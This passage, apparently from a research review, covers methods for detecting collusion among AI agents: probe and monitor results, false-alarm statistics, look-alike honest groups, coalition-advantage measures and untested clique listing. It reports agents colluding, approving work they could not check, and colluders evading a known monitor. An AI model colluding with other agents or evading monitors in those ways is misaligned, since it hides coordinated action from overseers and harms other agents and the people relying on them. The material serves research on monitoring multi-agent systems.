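On blackjack, the best statistic for each of the four models tested reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. The other tasks were harder, and the best statistic caught only 38% of their collusion runs when false alarms were limited to 1%. The true false-alarm rate could be above that limit, because only 36 of the 72 runs were honest, and zero false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

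No single statistic was best everywhere, and the paper gives a reason to expect this. A monitor should use the highest score over time when colluders reveal themselves rarely but clearly, and the average score when they do so constantly but faintly.

A monitor that tests the same agents repeatedly also accumulates false alarms. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tests is 63%. One remedy in the paper is to multiply the likelihood ratios from successive rounds and raise an alarm only when the product reaches 100. If the model of honest behaviour is correct, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The researchers left large-scale tests of this method to later work.

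Collusion was much harder to detect when nobody had asked the agents to collude. In another experiment, two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a bug hid too much of the work for them to check it. At least one agent approved anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The paper counts these rounds as collusion but acknowledges that some may have been poor judgement. The statistic based on the highest scorers had an AUROC of 0.51, and the best of the five statistics reached 0.73.

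### Honest groups that look like colluders

In NARCBench's training data, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had an instruction to collude. In November 2026 Mohsin and Rahman showed how much this matters by adding honest groups that resemble colluders. Some agents received the same instruction but refused it, and others coordinated in a private channel for a legitimate reason. Other agents openly preferred the ring's option, and some groups faced cost pressure to choose it.

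The simulated committees have three to eight agents, and any number from one to all but one of them may collude. The test set contains 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest episodes, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 19 false alarms. The table shows how many attempts each detector caught at that rate before the committee voted.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Flagging any vote for the ring's option | 0% |
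| NARCBench probe | 7% |
| Best language model reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Best probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse | 45% |
| Probe trained with look-alike groups as honest examples | 86% |

Test results depend heavily on when the detector is run. After the vote, looking for votes for the ring's option separates successful collusion from honest episodes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so a detector tested then may have detected only the outcome.

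The NARCBench probe did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused to collude. A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. In Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction, it flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators. It flagged only 19% of agents with no special instruction, so it would have looked far more accurate if those had been the only honest agents in the test.

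The 86% in the last row is also less impressive than it seems, because the probe had mostly been detecting the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text given to the model, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups that had received the instruction but never acted on it. Detecting the instruction may still be useful when the monitor can't see an agent's instructions, for instance because an attacker has slipped them in.

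Mohsin and Rahman extended the sorting shortcut to rings of unknown size by comparing the best group of each size. Their method identified the ring's members exactly, but for the same reason, this mostly means it identified which agents had received the instruction.

The probe trained on decisions comes closer to detecting collusion itself, but it misses more than half the attempts. If one group in 100 tried to collude, 69% of its alarms would be false, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate may not hold in practice. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the stronger probe between committee votes and code review without adjusting its threshold, its false-alarm rate rose from a nominal 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. When colluders knew about the monitor and had orders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%.

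### Whether the coalition acted

These detectors look for signs of intent in messages or activations, but the coalition advantage that *Colosseum* measured in the earlier experiment depends only on the agents' actions. The agents divide up hospital resources, software tasks or meeting times, and each earns a known reward. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members.

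Suppose two colluders each have a regret of 0.1, and their two teammates have regrets of 0.5 and 0.3. The coalition's advantage is the teammates' average regret minus the colluders' average, or 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Computing this doesn't require interpreting any messages, and talking about colluding without acting on it doesn't increase a pair's advantage.

The AI judge's ratings of the messages often disagreed with this measure. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the increase in a coalition's advantage and the increase in its rating was −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

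Monitoring only total performance can also miss collusion. In the hospital simulation, some coalitions were instructed to help themselves without lowering the total reward. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, the system did about as well as with honest agents, but the coalition usually did better than the other agents.

Coalition advantage can't find an unknown colluding group. Among groups of *k* agents, the one with the greatest advantage always consists of the *k* agents with the lowest regret, who may be skilled or lucky rather than colluding. The measure is more useful after another method has flagged a suspicious group, because it can show whether the members gained at the others' expense. It also requires known rewards, which many real tasks don't have.

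### Clique listing remains untested

None of these experiments lists the maximal cliques in a graph of AI agents and counts how many are colluding rings. GroupGuard's clique percolation is the nearest equivalent, but its main tests use rings of only two agents.

In *Enhancing Graph Clustering in Dynamic Networks with Distributed Online Life-Long Learning*, Ramamoorthy, Vaidyanathan and Sundaram propose using graph clustering to find agents that collude to inflate one another's reputations. They report an 11.8% improvement in accuracy on Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers and their citations. That figure measures how well the clusters match the papers' subjects, so it isn't evidence that the method catches colluding agents.

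The existing benchmarks can't test clique listing properly. In a committee or any other group chat, public messages link every agent to every other, so the whole graph is one clique regardless of who is colluding. A useful test would need hundreds of agents, honest teams that also form cliques, and rings of known size. Researchers could use Jecmen and colleagues' design, planting rings in the logs of honest agents and counting how many innocent cliques a monitor would have to investigate before it reached each ring. The German wiki that Murtuza analysed has enough agents, but it has no innocent users, so researchers can't use it to measure a false-alarm rate.
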